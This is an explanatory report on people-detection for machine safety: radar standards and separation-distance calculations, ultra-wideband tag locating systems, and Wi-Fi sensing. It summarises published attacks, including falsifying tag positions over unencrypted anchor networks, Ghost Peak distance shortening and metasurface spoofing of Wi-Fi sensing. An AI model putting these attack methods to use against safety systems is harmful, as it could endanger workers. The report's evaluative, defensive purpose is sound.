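*Safety of machinery* (2023), the radar part of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) 61496 series, sets the requirements for detecting adults in industrial workplaces with fixed radars. The radar must detect a person who is stationary or moving at up to 1.6 m/s. Its design must also allow for influences such as steam, metal chips, the floor material and other radars nearby.

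Radar software often discards stationary objects, which makes a motionless person hard to detect, but breathing still moves the person's chest. When the chest moves 1 mm toward a 60 GHz radar, the signal's round trip shortens by 2 mm, or 0.4 wavelengths, which shifts the phase of the echo by 144 degrees.

A small metal reflector takes the place of the person in this test. According to Nafisi, it has a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar) of 0.17 m² and moves 2 mm forward and back at 2 mm/s. Other tests add disturbances, and Nafisi ran several of them on two evaluation boards.

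| Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| Four identical radars nearby, restarted at least ten times in two hours | No loss of detection |
| A 40 m² reflector outside the zone, still or moving | Target still detected inside the zone |
| Metal object 5 cm from the radar, hiding about 90% of a person | Fewer detections, but zone still reported as occupied |
| Foil over half the transmitting antennas | Much stronger signal at close range, which software could use to detect the cover |

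The boards passed at 5.5 m with a slightly weaker reflector than the specification requires, and responded in about 100 milliseconds. The results are encouraging, but they come from the chip's maker, and the boards ran without the self-tests that a certified product needs. A handful of trials is also too few to show how often a radar misses people.

IEC also limits how long a faulty radar may let the machine run. If a single fault leaves the radar unable to detect anything, the radar must lock the machine out within its normal response time. If the fault only weakens detection, the radar has five seconds to lock the machine out. A person can walk 8 m in that time, so someone could reach the robot before the lock-out. The risk is small because the fault and the entry must coincide. With ten entries an hour, the chance that one falls within a given five-second period is about 1.4%.

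### The separation distance

Even a perfect radar is useless if it detects a person too close to the robot. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third and current edition of ISO 13855, sets out how to calculate the minimum distance between the edge of the detection zone and the hazard. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers, gives the basic formula as

S = K × T + D + Z

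where K is the approach speed, T is the time from detection until the hazard has ended, and D is how far a person can reach past the edge of the zone before the device reacts. Z covers other allowances, such as measurement errors.

At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 0.8 m if the radar and robot together take 0.5 seconds to detect the person and stop. The allowance for the person's reach is often larger. Leuze adds 1.2 m if the top of the zone is no higher than 1 m, because a person could lean over it with an arm outstretched, and 0.85 m if the top is at 1.4 m or higher. The table includes a typical allowance of 0.1 m for uncertainty in the robot's position.

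| Part of the distance | Low zone (top at 1 m) | High zone (top at 1.4 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking for 0.5 seconds | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| Reach | 1.20 m | 0.85 m |
| Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 2.10 m | 1.75 m |

A device that can detect smaller objects needs a shorter safety distance. In DGUV's example, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, a camera or laser device that can detect an object 55 mm wide needs 0.97 m, because it reacts to a person's arm. A device that can detect only objects of 70 mm or more needs at least 1.45 m. A slower response increases the distance. Leuze offers a setting that makes its radar more tolerant of electromagnetic interference but raises the maximum response time from 100 to 200 milliseconds, which adds 0.16 m.

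The calculation depends on how people behave. ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. DGUV reports that measurements of 20 people working beside a virtual robot confirmed the walking speed, but their assembly task gave them no reason to run. Schneider and Chevrier assume 3.6 m/s in a simplified example. A person running at that speed covers 1.8 m in half a second, more than the whole distance for the high zone in the table.

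People can also crawl under the zone. In DGUV's tests with 43 school students, 41 got through a 30 cm gap and only one through a 20 cm gap. The current standard therefore limits the gap to 20 cm, unless a risk assessment shows that up to 30 cm is safe. The tests concerned cameras and laser scanners, but a gap under a radar zone poses the same problem.

Many factories add an outer zone in which the robot slows down before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells with laser scanners in which the robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one. The study found this rule sufficient and easy for a safety assessor to understand. However, the rule uses the measured distance, not just a yes-or-no signal, so errors in that distance change the robot's speed. If the boundaries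 are at 1.75 m and 3.75 m, the robot should run at half its normal speed when a person is at 2.75 m. If the sensor overestimates that distance by 0.5 m, the robot runs at 75% of normal speed instead.

### Radar on moving machines

IEC's radar specification doesn't cover moving radars, but Leuze permits its sensors on vehicles travelling at up to 4 m/s. Leuze calculates the safety distance for these vehicles using their speed, and assumes that the person recognises the danger and stands still. At 2 m/s, with a detection time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds, the distance is 1.4 m.

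A distracted person might keep walking toward the vehicle. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the vehicle brakes steadily, it is still moving at about 0.55 m/s when they collide. The collision may be minor, but a heavy vehicle could still trap the person against a wall.

A vehicle with a moving radar also stops for stationary objects. Once it has stopped, the software filters these objects out, and the vehicle may start again and then stop a moment later. Leuze suggests requiring a manual restart, or adding control logic that keeps the vehicle stopped after several attempts to restart.

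### Missed people and unnecessary stops

Leuze's manual lists conditions in which its radar may miss a person. The radar can detect someone entering from up to 9 m away, but breathing only from up to 5 m. In the default mode, Leuze guarantees detection of a person entering only if they move at 0.1 m/s or faster, which is about the speed of the slowest crawlers in DGUV's tests. A metal object or the robot's own arm can also hide a person.

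The restart is particularly dangerous because a person inside the zone may be lying down or working without moving much. After a stop, Leuze's radar becomes more sensitive so that it can detect small movements. If the operator sets the restart delay to less than four seconds, the radar can no longer reliably detect breathing. To detect the chest of a person lying down, the sensor may need to be mounted at least 2.5 m high and tilted steeply downward.

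With its standard settings, the radar can't detect someone who is motionless and not breathing, as an accident victim might be. An optional setting also looks for stationary objects, but Leuze doesn't guarantee that it finds them all. Because of these gaps, someone may still need to check the area before restarting the machine. *How Inxpect 3D radar sets the standard*, by the radar distributor fortop, summarizes the restart rules in ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot installations. Operators must be able to see the whole protected area from the control station. If they can't, the installation needs sensors that detect people inside. If sensors aren't feasible, a worker must press reset buttons in sequence within a time limit, and the last button must be outside the area and out of reach from inside it.

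Unnecessary stops have many causes, including rain, puddles and vibrating machinery. Movement just outside the zone can also delay a restart, because Leuze's system checks up to 35 cm beyond the boundary. An operator can reduce some of these stops by raising the system's detection threshold. But after an increase of 20 dB, Leuze guarantees detection only of objects that reflect at least 100 times as strongly as its reference person, and it warns that detection of people is no longer guaranteed.

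Frequent stops can weaken protection because they give workers a reason to bypass the system, as DGUV notes. In its study with the virtual robot, people entered the protected zone less often when an outer zone warned them first, though some workers still took more risks than others.

Most of the detailed performance figures come from manufacturers, and independent measurements of missed people and unnecessary stops are scarce. *Millimeter-wave Foresight Sensing for Safety and Resilience in Autonomous Operations* (2022), an academic study, measured the radar reflection from a person as 1.55 at 1 m, 1.88 at 2 m and 1.32 at 4 m on a relative scale. These measurements show that a person reflects enough for radar to detect at these distances, but they don't show how often a safety radar would miss someone in a busy factory.

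### When a learned classifier decides what is a person

Leuze's radar reacts to movement and echo strength and does not need to recognise a person. A classifier that could distinguish people from steam, forklifts and swinging cables might prevent many unnecessary stops. Axis already sells surveillance radars with a deep-learning classifier that distinguishes people from vehicles. A wrong label in surveillance might mean a missed alert, but a safety radar that labels a person as a forklift could leave the robot running.

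Even a very accurate classifier could fall far short of SIL 2. If it recognises people in 99.9% of entries and there are ten entries an hour, it misses one person every 100 hours on average. Repeated scans may not help, because a worker carrying a large metal sheet might look unfamiliar in every scan. A hardware self-test wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

A safer design would let the classifier control only the outer zone, where the robot slows down. Any movement inside the separation distance would still stop the robot, however the classifier labeled it. This would avoid some unnecessary slowing without adding a new way to miss a person close to the robot, but most unnecessary stops would remain.

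ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies its performance requirements to safety functions. If the classifier's decision can prevent a stop, the classifier is part of the safety function and has to meet the same performance level as the rest of it. Proving that it does is difficult because component failure rates don't measure how often a classifier mislabels people.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. Manufacturers of most other devices that detect people may do the assessment themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. Leuze lists IEC's radar specification as not harmonised, so a radar may need outside assessment even if it has no learned classifier.

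The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a classifier that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale. The difference matters less for safety than the term suggests, because a frozen classifier can also fail on radar echoes unlike those it was trained on. If a factory retrains the classifier and this creates a risk that the manufacturer didn't plan for, the factory may take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

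Machines with self-evolving control systems must also record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records should help investigators after an accident. They are less useful for finding near misses, because if the radar fails to detect a person, the record may show only an empty zone. Investigators would need another source, such as a camera, to discover the error.

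The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. IEC's interference tests use other radars and steady radio signals, which don't represent an attacker who adapts to the radar. A false object would only stop the robot, but the *MadRadar* experiment showed that false clutter can hide a real car. The same method might hide a person. A safety radar can limit this risk by stopping the robot when the background signal is too strong for reliable detection, although an attacker could then halt production by raising that signal.

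## Ultra-wideband tags that mark safety zones in factories

A safety radar reacts to anyone who enters its zone, but it can't tell a trained technician from a visitor, and the zone usually stays in one place. Some factories and warehouses therefore give workers tags that transmit ultra-wideband signals. Software locates each tag several times a second and can slow or stop the machines near it, so a zone can follow a forklift or change with the production line. However, the system protects only people who are wearing a working tag.

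### Finding a tag from arrival times

A real-time locating system consists of tags, fixed receivers called anchors and usually a central server. Systems that track people often use the time difference of arrival. The tag sends a short signal, and each anchor records when it arrives. The server doesn't know when the tag transmitted, so it can't work out a distance from one arrival time. It compares two anchors instead:

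d₂ − d₁ = c(t₂ − t₁)

The tag's position can be calculated from differences in when its signal reaches each anchor. Suppose two anchors are 20 m apart and the signal reaches the first one 20 nanoseconds earlier. The tag is then 6 m closer to the first anchor. If it is on the straight line between them, it is 7 m from the first and 13 m from the second. Other points also fit, and together they form a curve across the floor. A third anchor adds a second curve, and the tag is where the two cross.

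The arrival times are useful only if the anchors' clocks agree. *UWB Real Time Locating Systems* (Palanca, Cremona and Gordon, 2022) describes how one reference anchor regularly sends a signal to the others, which the server uses to convert all the arrival times to a common clock. The server has to correct each clock's rate as well as its starting point. In 150 milliseconds, two clocks whose rates differ by one part in a million drift apart by 150 nanoseconds, the time a radio signal takes to travel 45 m.

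Other systems measure distance directly by two-way ranging. *Ultra-Wideband for Distance Measurement and Positioning in Functional Safety Applications*, by Peserico, Fedullo and colleagues, describes robots that carry the anchors themselves and stop when a worker's tag comes too close. These robots don't need a server to calculate the distance.

### From a position to a warning or a stop

The simplest use of a tag's position is a geofence, a boundary on the server's map. When the tag crosses it, the server alerts a controller, which stops the machine or slows the vehicle.

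Engineers can also use machine learning to try to predict collisions. In *An Industrial IoT-based Feedback System for Collision Prevention in Worksites*, Yong, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on about ten minutes of movement along eight routes in an area of 9 by 14 m. The network predicted the paths of a worker and a forklift hidden from each other by an office. If the predicted paths came too close, the worker's wearable device vibrated, sounded an alarm and showed where the forklift was coming from.

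The paper gives a total delay of 56.4 milliseconds, although the three stages it lists add up to about 79 milliseconds. Either delay would be short enough for a warning. The small number of training routes is a bigger concern, because the network may predict badly when a worker turns back to pick up a dropped tool. Prediction also magnifies errors in position. If these errors make the speed estimate wrong by 0.3 m/s, the predicted position two seconds ahead is wrong by 0.6 m.

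### An unprotected link in two commercial systems

Palanca and colleagues, who work for the security company Nozomi Networks, tested kits from two vendors, Sewio and Avalue. They examined the ordinary Ethernet or Wi-Fi network that carries arrival times from the anchors to the server, not the ultra-wideband signal, and found that neither system encrypted the arrival times. Each message had a checksum, which detects accidental damage, but anyone who changes a message can also recalculate its checksum. IEEE 802.15.4z, a 2020 amendment that strengthened the security of ultra-wideband signals, leaves the design of this network to vendors.

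To falsify a tag's position, the researchers needed access to that network, the timing data on it and the anchors' coordinates. The coordinates were the hardest to get because installers enter them by hand and the system never transmits them, but rough estimates were enough. Palanca and colleagues report that when the coordinates were wrong by less than 10%, the average error in a tag's position was about 50 cm in a 6 by 5 m room. The main obstacle for a real attacker is network access, which requires a compromised computer on the network, a physical connection or the Wi-Fi password.

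For the demonstration, the researchers connected the Sewio system to an industrial controller and an electric motor. The controller stopped the motor when a tag entered the zone and restarted it when the tag left. The researchers then changed the arrival times to stop the motor at will and to restart it while a tag was close by. The system gave no warning, because the false positions resembled the tag's normal movements.

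The researchers had programmed the controller to restart automatically, so the restart is less alarming than it sounds. Under the rules for robot installations described in the previous section, a robot could not restart just because a tag appeared to leave. But requiring a manual restart doesn't help if the false position hides a worker's approach, because the machine never stops.

The demonstration could also fail without an attacker. The controller stopped the motor only when it received an alert, so a lost alert would leave the motor running. A locating system could instead send a regular all-clear, as the safety radar does, and the machine would stop if one was late. This would protect against lost messages but not false ones.

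Encryption is a defence against the false messages. On the Avalue system, Palanca and colleagues sent the anchors' data through an encrypted connection, which worked but overloaded the anchors and delayed the positions. The researchers compensated by lengthening the interval between synchronisation signals from 150 to 500 milliseconds, which made the positions less accurate. If a clock's rate changes by one part in a billion after a synchronisation signal, the resulting error grows to 4.5 cm in 150 milliseconds and 15 cm in 500. Anchors designed for encryption would probably avoid most of this loss of accuracy. The researchers couldn't try encryption on the Sewio system because they lacked the necessary access to its anchors.

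### What vendors have fixed

Nozomi Networks' *UWB RTLS Vulnerability Confirmed in Ubisense Dimension4 3D Tracking System* reports that the company reproduced the same weaknesses on a third vendor's system, and that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was preparing an industry-wide alert.

Vendors have since repaired parts of their server software. CISA's *Sewio RTLS Studio* lists several flaws, including one that allows an attacker to start or stop services on the server, and notes that version 3.0.0 fixes some of them. In the 2024 advisory *SSA-093430*, Siemens told customers to update their locating software and protect traffic between the server and its client programs, such as with a virtual private network. A year later, CISA's *Siemens SIMATIC RTLS Locating Manager* described another flaw that could let a logged-in user gain administrator rights.

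These repairs matter because, as Nozomi Networks points out, the server is usually connected to both the anchors' network and the office network, so an intruder in the office may be able to reach it. The repairs cover the server and its users, but not the arrival times that the anchors send to it. To protect those, the usual advice is still to keep the anchors on a separate, guarded network, as Siemens already required in its 2021 instructions, though this doesn't stop someone who can physically connect to the cable.

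Another approach is to remove the link to the server. In an interview with Robotics & Automation News (2026), the vendor Redpoint says that each of its vehicles calculates positions on board and doesn't wait for a server. The vehicle still relies on the radio signals it receives.

### How an attacker can shorten a measured distance

IEEE 802.15.4z protects the timing of a signal with a scrambled timestamp sequence. The two devices share a secret key and use it to generate a new series of 4,096 pulses for each message. An attacker can't predict the series, so they can't send it early to make the distance look shorter.

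The weakness is in how the receiver recognises the sequence. Because the pulses are weak and reflections overlap, the receiver compares the whole expected sequence with the received signal at successive moments and looks for the best match, instead of checking the pulses one by one. The strongest match may come from a reflection, so the receiver also searches for a weaker, earlier match that could be the direct signal. Interference can produce a false early match by chance.

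*Ghost Peak* (Leu, Camurati and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can shorten the distances that real devices measure. The tests covered iPhones and other products with Apple's U1 chip, including when paired with chips from NXP and Qorvo. The attacker didn't know the key and used a $65 device placed about 30 cm from one or both targets. Between 1.9% and 4.3% of measurements were too short, by up to 12.45 m, compared with a normal error of 10 to 20 cm. The attacker couldn't control the size of the error or choose which measurement it affected.

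This attack shortens the measured distance, so it could unlock a car whose key is far away. A robot that measures its distance to a worker would only stop unnecessarily. At ten measurements a second and a success rate of 4%, it would get a false distance every 2.5 seconds on average, which could halt production but wouldn't make a nearby worker seem farther away. But when software calculates a worker's position from distances to several fixed anchors, one shortened distance pulls that position toward the anchor, which may make the worker seem farther from a dangerous machine. Leu and colleagues tested only two-way ranging, so their success rates don't apply directly to systems that use arrival-time differences.

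Filtering out sudden jumps in distance as a defence can be unsafe in a factory. Leu and colleagues found that one of Apple's software frameworks discards any distance more than 1 m from the median of the last 11. At ten measurements a second, that median is about half a second old. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s and a vehicle approaching at 2 m/s get 1.8 m closer in that time, so the filter would discard the correct distances just before a collision.

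A stricter receiver, which ignores weak early matches, resists the attack better, but it also misses genuine direct signals that a person or machine has weakened, so the worker appears further away than they are. The standard doesn't specify how a receiver should decide which matches to ignore, and manufacturers keep their methods secret. The scrambled sequence is also optional. According to *Beyond Feasibility* (2026), one of the four modes in the standard leaves it out, so a buyer can't tell from an "802.15.4z" label whether a system uses it.

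### Errors in ordinary use

Ultra-wideband hardware can record arrival times in steps equivalent to about 5 mm of distance, but errors in a factory are much larger. In *Testing Scenario for Comparison of Real-time Locating System in Automotive Manufacturing*, Krugh, Waldherr and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial systems on a full-scale simulated assembly line with BMW. The vendors helped install and calibrate their own equipment, and the researchers asked them to switch off any smoothing.

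When the tags were still, 95% of readings were within 0.24 m of the true position at six of eight places. At the other two, 95% were within 0.40 m and 0.89 m. At the worst place, half of the readings were within 6 cm of their average, but that average was 0.89 m from the true position. Software that used the steadiness of the readings to estimate their accuracy would have rated them as reliable.

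Di Rienzo, Miglionico and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Accuracy in Industrial Safety Monitoring*, tested a commercial kit in a University of Pisa laboratory that contained metal structures and sources of interference. The manufacturer promises errors below 0.30 m, but the average error was 0.36 m in the best arrangement and 0.74 m in the worst. Peserico and colleagues found that obstacles made the measured distances between two devices too long.

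| Test | Average error | Larger errors |
|---|---|---|
| Krugh and colleagues, position on a simulated assembly line | 0.13–0.89 m | 95% within 0.15–0.89 m |
| Di Rienzo and colleagues, position in a laboratory | 0.36–0.74 m | Not reported |
| Peserico and colleagues, distance with a clear path | 0.02 m | Up to 0.12 m |
| Peserico and colleagues, distance with obstacles in the room | 0.14–0.29 m | Up to 0.42 m |
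| Peserico and colleagues, distance between two rooms | 0.57 m | Up to 1.33 m |

The dangerous errors are those that make a distance too long, because the robot then stops too late. Peserico and colleagues argue that the safety software can allow for them. That is reasonable if the allowance covers the worst blocked path in the building, but in the indoor test described earlier, a quarter of errors on blocked paths exceeded 3.79 m. Their own filter is also loose, since it accepts a movement of up to 0.5 m in 25 milliseconds, or 20 m/s, much faster than anyone can run.

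Some of a tag's readings never arrive. When an experimenter walked around the assembly line, Krugh and colleagues received 83% of the expected readings from a tag on the head, 82% from one on the chest and 52% from one on the wrist, where the body often blocked the signal. Outside the intended coverage area, they received 35% of the wrist tag's expected readings.

Suppose a machine stops whenever it misses four readings in a row from a chest tag that transmits eight times a second. If each reading has an independent 18% chance of being lost, the machine will stop about 25 times an hour for each worker. Real losses come in clusters, because a worker may stand with their back to the anchors for a while, so the gaps are probably fewer but longer. Allowing more missed readings would cause fewer stops, but the machine would run longer without an up-to-date position for the worker.

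### The cost in floor space

These errors and delays increase the separation distance. An extra position error of 0.3 m adds the same amount to the distance, and an extra delay of 0.2 seconds adds 0.32 m at the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Together they increase the 1.75 m calculated earlier for a radar with a high zone to 2.37 m, which means a circular zone takes up over 80% more floor space.

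An allowance of 0.3 m would have been too small at the two worst places on the simulated assembly line. Allowing 0.89 m there increases the distance to 2.96 m. Tolerating half a second without a reading adds 0.8 m more. If a vehicle is approaching the worker at 2 m/s, the 0.2-second delay adds 0.72 m instead of 0.32 m. The calculation requires the longest credible delay and the largest credible error, but vendors and researchers often report averages.

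### People without tags

A tag-based locating system can't detect a visitor without a tag, a worker whose tag has a dead battery or someone who left their tag in a jacket. The Pisa researchers therefore combined tags with a camera and a neural network that recognises people, forklifts, helmets and safety vests. The software matches each person in the image with a tag up to about 0.7 m away and raises an alarm if someone has no matching tag. The tags also locate workers the camera can't see.

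The combination worked in all six staged scenarios, with an average delay of about 100 milliseconds. The scenarios show that the rules work as intended, but they don't measure how often the system would miss someone. One scenario used a wheeled cart in place of the forklift, and the researchers didn't test severe reflections. The camera often missed people who were more than 8 m away or hidden behind others. The system might also match an untagged visitor to the tag of a worker standing next to them.

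The system only raises alarms, and its settings would need to change before it could control a machine. One alarm sounds when a worker and a forklift are less than 1 m apart and getting closer. If they approach each other at a combined 3.6 m/s, they meet 0.28 seconds after coming within 1 m, and the system uses up 0.1 seconds of that time. The threshold is adjustable, but it would have to be several metres to be useful.

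The software also responds to failures too slowly for a safety function. It checks every 10 seconds whether the camera and the locating system are still sending data, and a person can walk 16 m in that time. If either has failed, the software continues with what Di Rienzo and colleagues call "relaxed safety constraints". Without tag positions, for example, it no longer warns of a collision with a forklift. This is sensible for a system that only adds warnings to other protection, but a system that workers rely on to stop machines should stop them when the camera or locating system fails.

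Fraunhofer IOSB's *SafeInLoc*, a German research project, has built a similar demonstrator with tags, two cameras and zones that users can redraw in software. The project lists detecting a "person without tag" to functional safety standards as a next step, which suggests that this problem is still unsolved.

### The claim of a safety rating

Qorvo's *Redefining Industrial Safety and Efficiency with Ultra Wideband Technology* (2026) makes a stronger claim for Redpoint's system, which is already on the market, calling it "SIL2-compliant" and "safety-certified", with "over 99% reliability". Qorvo supplies the chips, so it has an interest in the claim, and it doesn't name a certificate or the body that issued it. It also reports a 95% reduction in workplace accidents without saying what the baseline was.

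The 99% figure probably refers to the share of messages that arrive or the share of time the system is in service. Either could be compatible with SIL 2, provided that vehicles stop when messages fail to arrive. The figure can't be the share of entries detected, because a system that missed 1% of entries would be far outside SIL 2, as the radar calculation showed.

Making vehicles stop when messages fail is harder with tags than with a radar. If a vehicle receives no signal from a tag, the battery may be empty, a metal rack may be blocking the signal, or the worker may have gone home. The system needs a record of who is in the area, for example from gates that check each tag on entry, and must stop the vehicles if it loses contact with any of those tags. Anyone who gets past the gate without a tag remains unprotected.

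Such a system could plausibly earn a SIL 2 rating for its electronics and its handling of lost or late messages. As with radar, the rating would not show that the measurements are correct. A buyer would need to know how much position error the certification allows for, whether anyone tested the system in a building with similar obstacles, and what protects people without tags. Without those answers, it is safer to use tags to slow vehicles early and leave the final stop to a certified scanner or radar that detects anyone in the way.

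## Faked human movement in Wi-Fi sensing

Unlike ultra-wideband tags, which locate only the people who wear them, Wi-Fi sensing can detect people without tags, and it uses routers and other devices that many buildings already have. Today it is used mainly for home security and care, where an error may mean a false alarm or an unnoticed fall. Researchers and standards bodies also expect radio sensing to help drones and factory robots avoid collisions, where a machine would act directly on the result.

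### From channel readings to an activity

Channel state information records how much the surroundings weaken the signal and shift its phase, separately for each of many narrow frequency bands and each pair of antennas. Many early systems used only the overall signal strength, which is easy to measure. However, Du, Hua and colleagues (2023) note in *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* that signal strength fluctuates because of reflections and the receiver's automatic gain control.

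People alter the channel by reflecting the signal. In the 5 GHz band, the wavelength is about 5.4 cm. If someone walks toward both devices at 1 m/s, the reflected path shortens by up to 2 m per second, and the phase of that reflection goes through up to about 37 full cycles in that time. Breathing changes the path much less, but a chest movement of 5 mm still shifts the phase by up to 67 degrees.

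The software can't easily calculate the person's distance from these readings. A 20 MHz channel can separate two paths only if their lengths differ by at least about 15 m, so in most rooms the readings combine the reflections from the person, the walls and the furniture into a single sum. Instead, the software corrects for clock errors, subtracts the part of the channel that stays constant and often converts the rest into a Doppler spectrogram, which shows how fast the lengths of the reflected paths were changing at each moment. Sitting down, for example, produces slower changes than clapping. A neural network trained on labelled recordings then picks the activity that fits best.

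### What IEEE 802.11bf standardises

Wi-Fi sensing long depended on a few devices that exposed their channel readings. Du and colleagues explain that most chip makers kept the readings private. A device could also change its transmit power or antenna settings during a measurement, which made the readings unreliable.

IEEE 802.11bf, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard, addresses both problems. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group published it on 26 September 2025. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 802.11bf Aims to Enable a New Application of WLAN Technology* describes how devices can tell one another what sensing they support, then request and set up the transmissions they need. In one procedure, the router starts the measurement and another device returns a report. The amendment covers unlicensed bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz, according to ANSI's *IEEE 802.11bf-2025* (2025).

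The amendment standardises how devices measure the channel but lets each manufacturer choose its own model to interpret the measurements, so one compliant product could report a room as empty while another reports it as occupied. *Towards Lawful ISAC in Cellular Networks* (2026) lists randomised device addresses and secure session keys as security features of the amendment. These protect identities and messages, but they don't show that a change in the channel came from a person. Lo Cigno, Gringoli and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Sensing*, note more generally that encryption protects digital data but not the physical properties of the radio signal that carries it.

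Wi-Fi sensing products are arriving quickly. *Temporal vs Spectral Resolution in CSI Reporting for Wi-Fi ISAC* (2026) reports that Comcast launched motion sensing on its home gateways in August 2026, and that Wi-Fi 8 devices should support the amendment. *Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025), a survey, describes a deployment on more than 10 million products that detected motion with 92.6% accuracy and cut false alarms from 63.1% to 8.4%. That may be good enough for a phone notification, but it is far from what a machine guard needs, since the safety radar in the earlier example could miss no more than one entry in ten million.

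### Copying the radio channel of a real event

In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) used a programmable metasurface to make Wi-Fi systems report breathing and movement that weren't happening. The metasurface is a flat panel, about 36 by 25 cm, with 256 small reflectors that can each flip the phase of the signal they return. The panel generates no Wi-Fi signal of its own and only changes how the existing one reflects.

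The researchers describe sensing as a chain:

event → signal → measurement → features → inferred event

When a person waves, for example, the moving arm changes the signal that reaches the receiver. The receiver computes channel state information from the signal, the software extracts features such as Doppler frequencies, and the classifier labels the movement as waving.

Earlier attacks imitated only the features that a classifier uses. RISiren, for example, switched a panel between two settings to produce the Doppler frequencies of a chosen event. This could fool a classifier that used those frequencies, but it left abrupt jumps in the raw channel that natural movement doesn't cause. Kortz and colleagues instead tried to reproduce the whole measurement from a recording of a real event. They used a neural network to predict how the panel's settings would change the channel, then searched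 for settings whose predicted effect matched the recording.

If a faked signal produced exactly the same measurement as real human movement, no check that used only that measurement could expose it. The classifier and any plausibility test would get the same numbers and give the same results. To tell the fake from real movement, the system would need other information, such as a reading from a second sensor.

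In practice, a copy only has to be close enough for the receiver's noise to hide the difference, so a noisy receiver is easier to fool. In the laboratory, when the panel had to match only one antenna pair at one frequency, the error contained about 0.02% of the signal's energy, two to three times the variation between repeated measurements. When it had to match 16 antenna pairs at 129 frequencies at once, the error rose to 0.2%. This copy of a person clapping kept the rough shape of the event but failed the researchers' test for being indistinguishable from the original.

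### Five attackers and their results

To choose the panel's settings, an attacker must know how they affect the victim's channel. Kortz and colleagues considered five ways to learn this. In each case, the attacker also had to place a panel in the victim's surroundings.

| Attacker | Source of knowledge | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest partner | Controls the device whose signals the victim uses for sensing | Close copies of single channel readings in the laboratory |
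| Eavesdropper | Overhears unencrypted channel reports | Three breathing monitors reported a false breathing rate |
| Builder of a replica | Rebuilds the victim's setup in another room | 34% of fakes classified as the intended activity |
| Owner of a nearby antenna | Measures the channel at a mirror-image position | 58% of fakes classified as the intended activity |
| Object cloner | Measures an object's reflection during one earlier visit | Copies of three objects' reflections |

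Wi-Fi devices regularly send the router a compressed description of the channel so that it can aim its signal. These reports are unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can read them. Kortz and colleagues recorded the reports while a person breathed 10 times a minute, then used the panel to reproduce them. Three published methods for measuring breathing gave 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute for the fake, and 10.5, 10.0 and 10.2 for the genuine recording. The panel altered the channel and a legitimate device correctly reported it, so the attacker forged no messages.

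This is strong evidence against relying on such reports alone, since the attack wasn't designed for any of the three methods. But the test used a single breathing rate, and breathing is probably easier to copy than most movements because it is slow and regular.

Activities were harder to fake. The classifier had to distinguish five activities (clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving) and correctly identified 92.0% of genuine recordings. With the nearby antenna, it assigned 58.0% of the fakes to the intended activity, compared with 20% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the fakes in time, the figure fell to 19.3%, so the classifier was responding to the copied motion and not just to a disturbed channel. With the replica, the figure was 34.0%, but this is weaker evidence because the results varied between test rounds with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points.

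These fakes were much less exact than the best laboratory copies. Across the 20 MHz channel, the error averaged about 3.5% of the signal's energy, so a check of the raw channel, which the trials didn't include, might have exposed many of them. But the 58% may understate the risk to a simple motion alarm, because most of the misclassified fakes were classified as clapping or walking, which would also set off the alarm. The classifier had no category for an empty room, so the trials don't show how often an alarm would have sounded.

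### What collision avoidance would add

The experiment had no robot or vehicle in the loop, and nobody moved during the attacks. The victim's channel can be written as

H = H_static + H_event + H_panel

where H_static covers the direct path and the reflections from walls and furniture, H_event the reflections from real movement, and H_panel the reflections from the panel. The attacker can't remove the static paths, and Kortz and colleagues assumed that H_event was zero. If people or furniture move after the attacker has measured the channel, the panel's settings become outdated. The panel also has to be near the sensing devices, and it works only in its own frequency band.

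The experiment therefore shows how to fake a person's presence, not how to hide someone. A fake person would only make a robot stop unnecessarily. To make an occupied room look exactly like an empty one, the panel would have to cancel H_event as the person moved, so the attacker would need to know the person's reflections at every moment. Covering the reflections with noise is easier. IRShield, an earlier system, does this by switching a panel at random to hide people's movements from eavesdroppers. A robot could respond to that kind of disturbance by stopping, as a safety radar can.

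A moving robot would make an exact copy harder to maintain. At 1 m/s, it travels one wavelength in 54 milliseconds, which changes how the panel's reflection combines with the others. The attacker would have to track the robot closely or use a copy that works from many positions. The most relevant test is object cloning, in which the panel imitated three stationary objects. As the panel moved along a 44 cm track, its reflection stayed closer to that of the intended object than any two objects' reflections were to each other. However, the test did not require sensing software to recognise the objects.

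Collision avoidance also needs a position and a speed, not just a label such as "walking". A convincing test would therefore use a moving robot with its normal tracking software and other sensors, place real people nearby, and record what the brakes or motors did. It would include many runs with and without the attack, and count unnecessary stops and missed people separately. Until someone runs such a test, the results are reason to distrust a single Wi-Fi link but are not enough to estimate the collision risk.

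### Perturbations that exploit the model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, designed to make the model give a wrong answer. The altered measurement still resembles the real event, so a better model might classify it correctly, but a perfect copy of a different event would fool even an ideal model.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested five types of neural network on two laboratory datasets and two collected with commercial devices in homes and offices. They compared unrestricted perturbations with perturbations constrained to resemble real radio disturbances, which vary smoothly over time and are consistent across frequencies and antennas. The table shows how often the attacks on activity recognition succeeded.

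| Attack | Laboratory data: unrestricted / realistic | Homes and offices: unrestricted / realistic |
|---|---|---|
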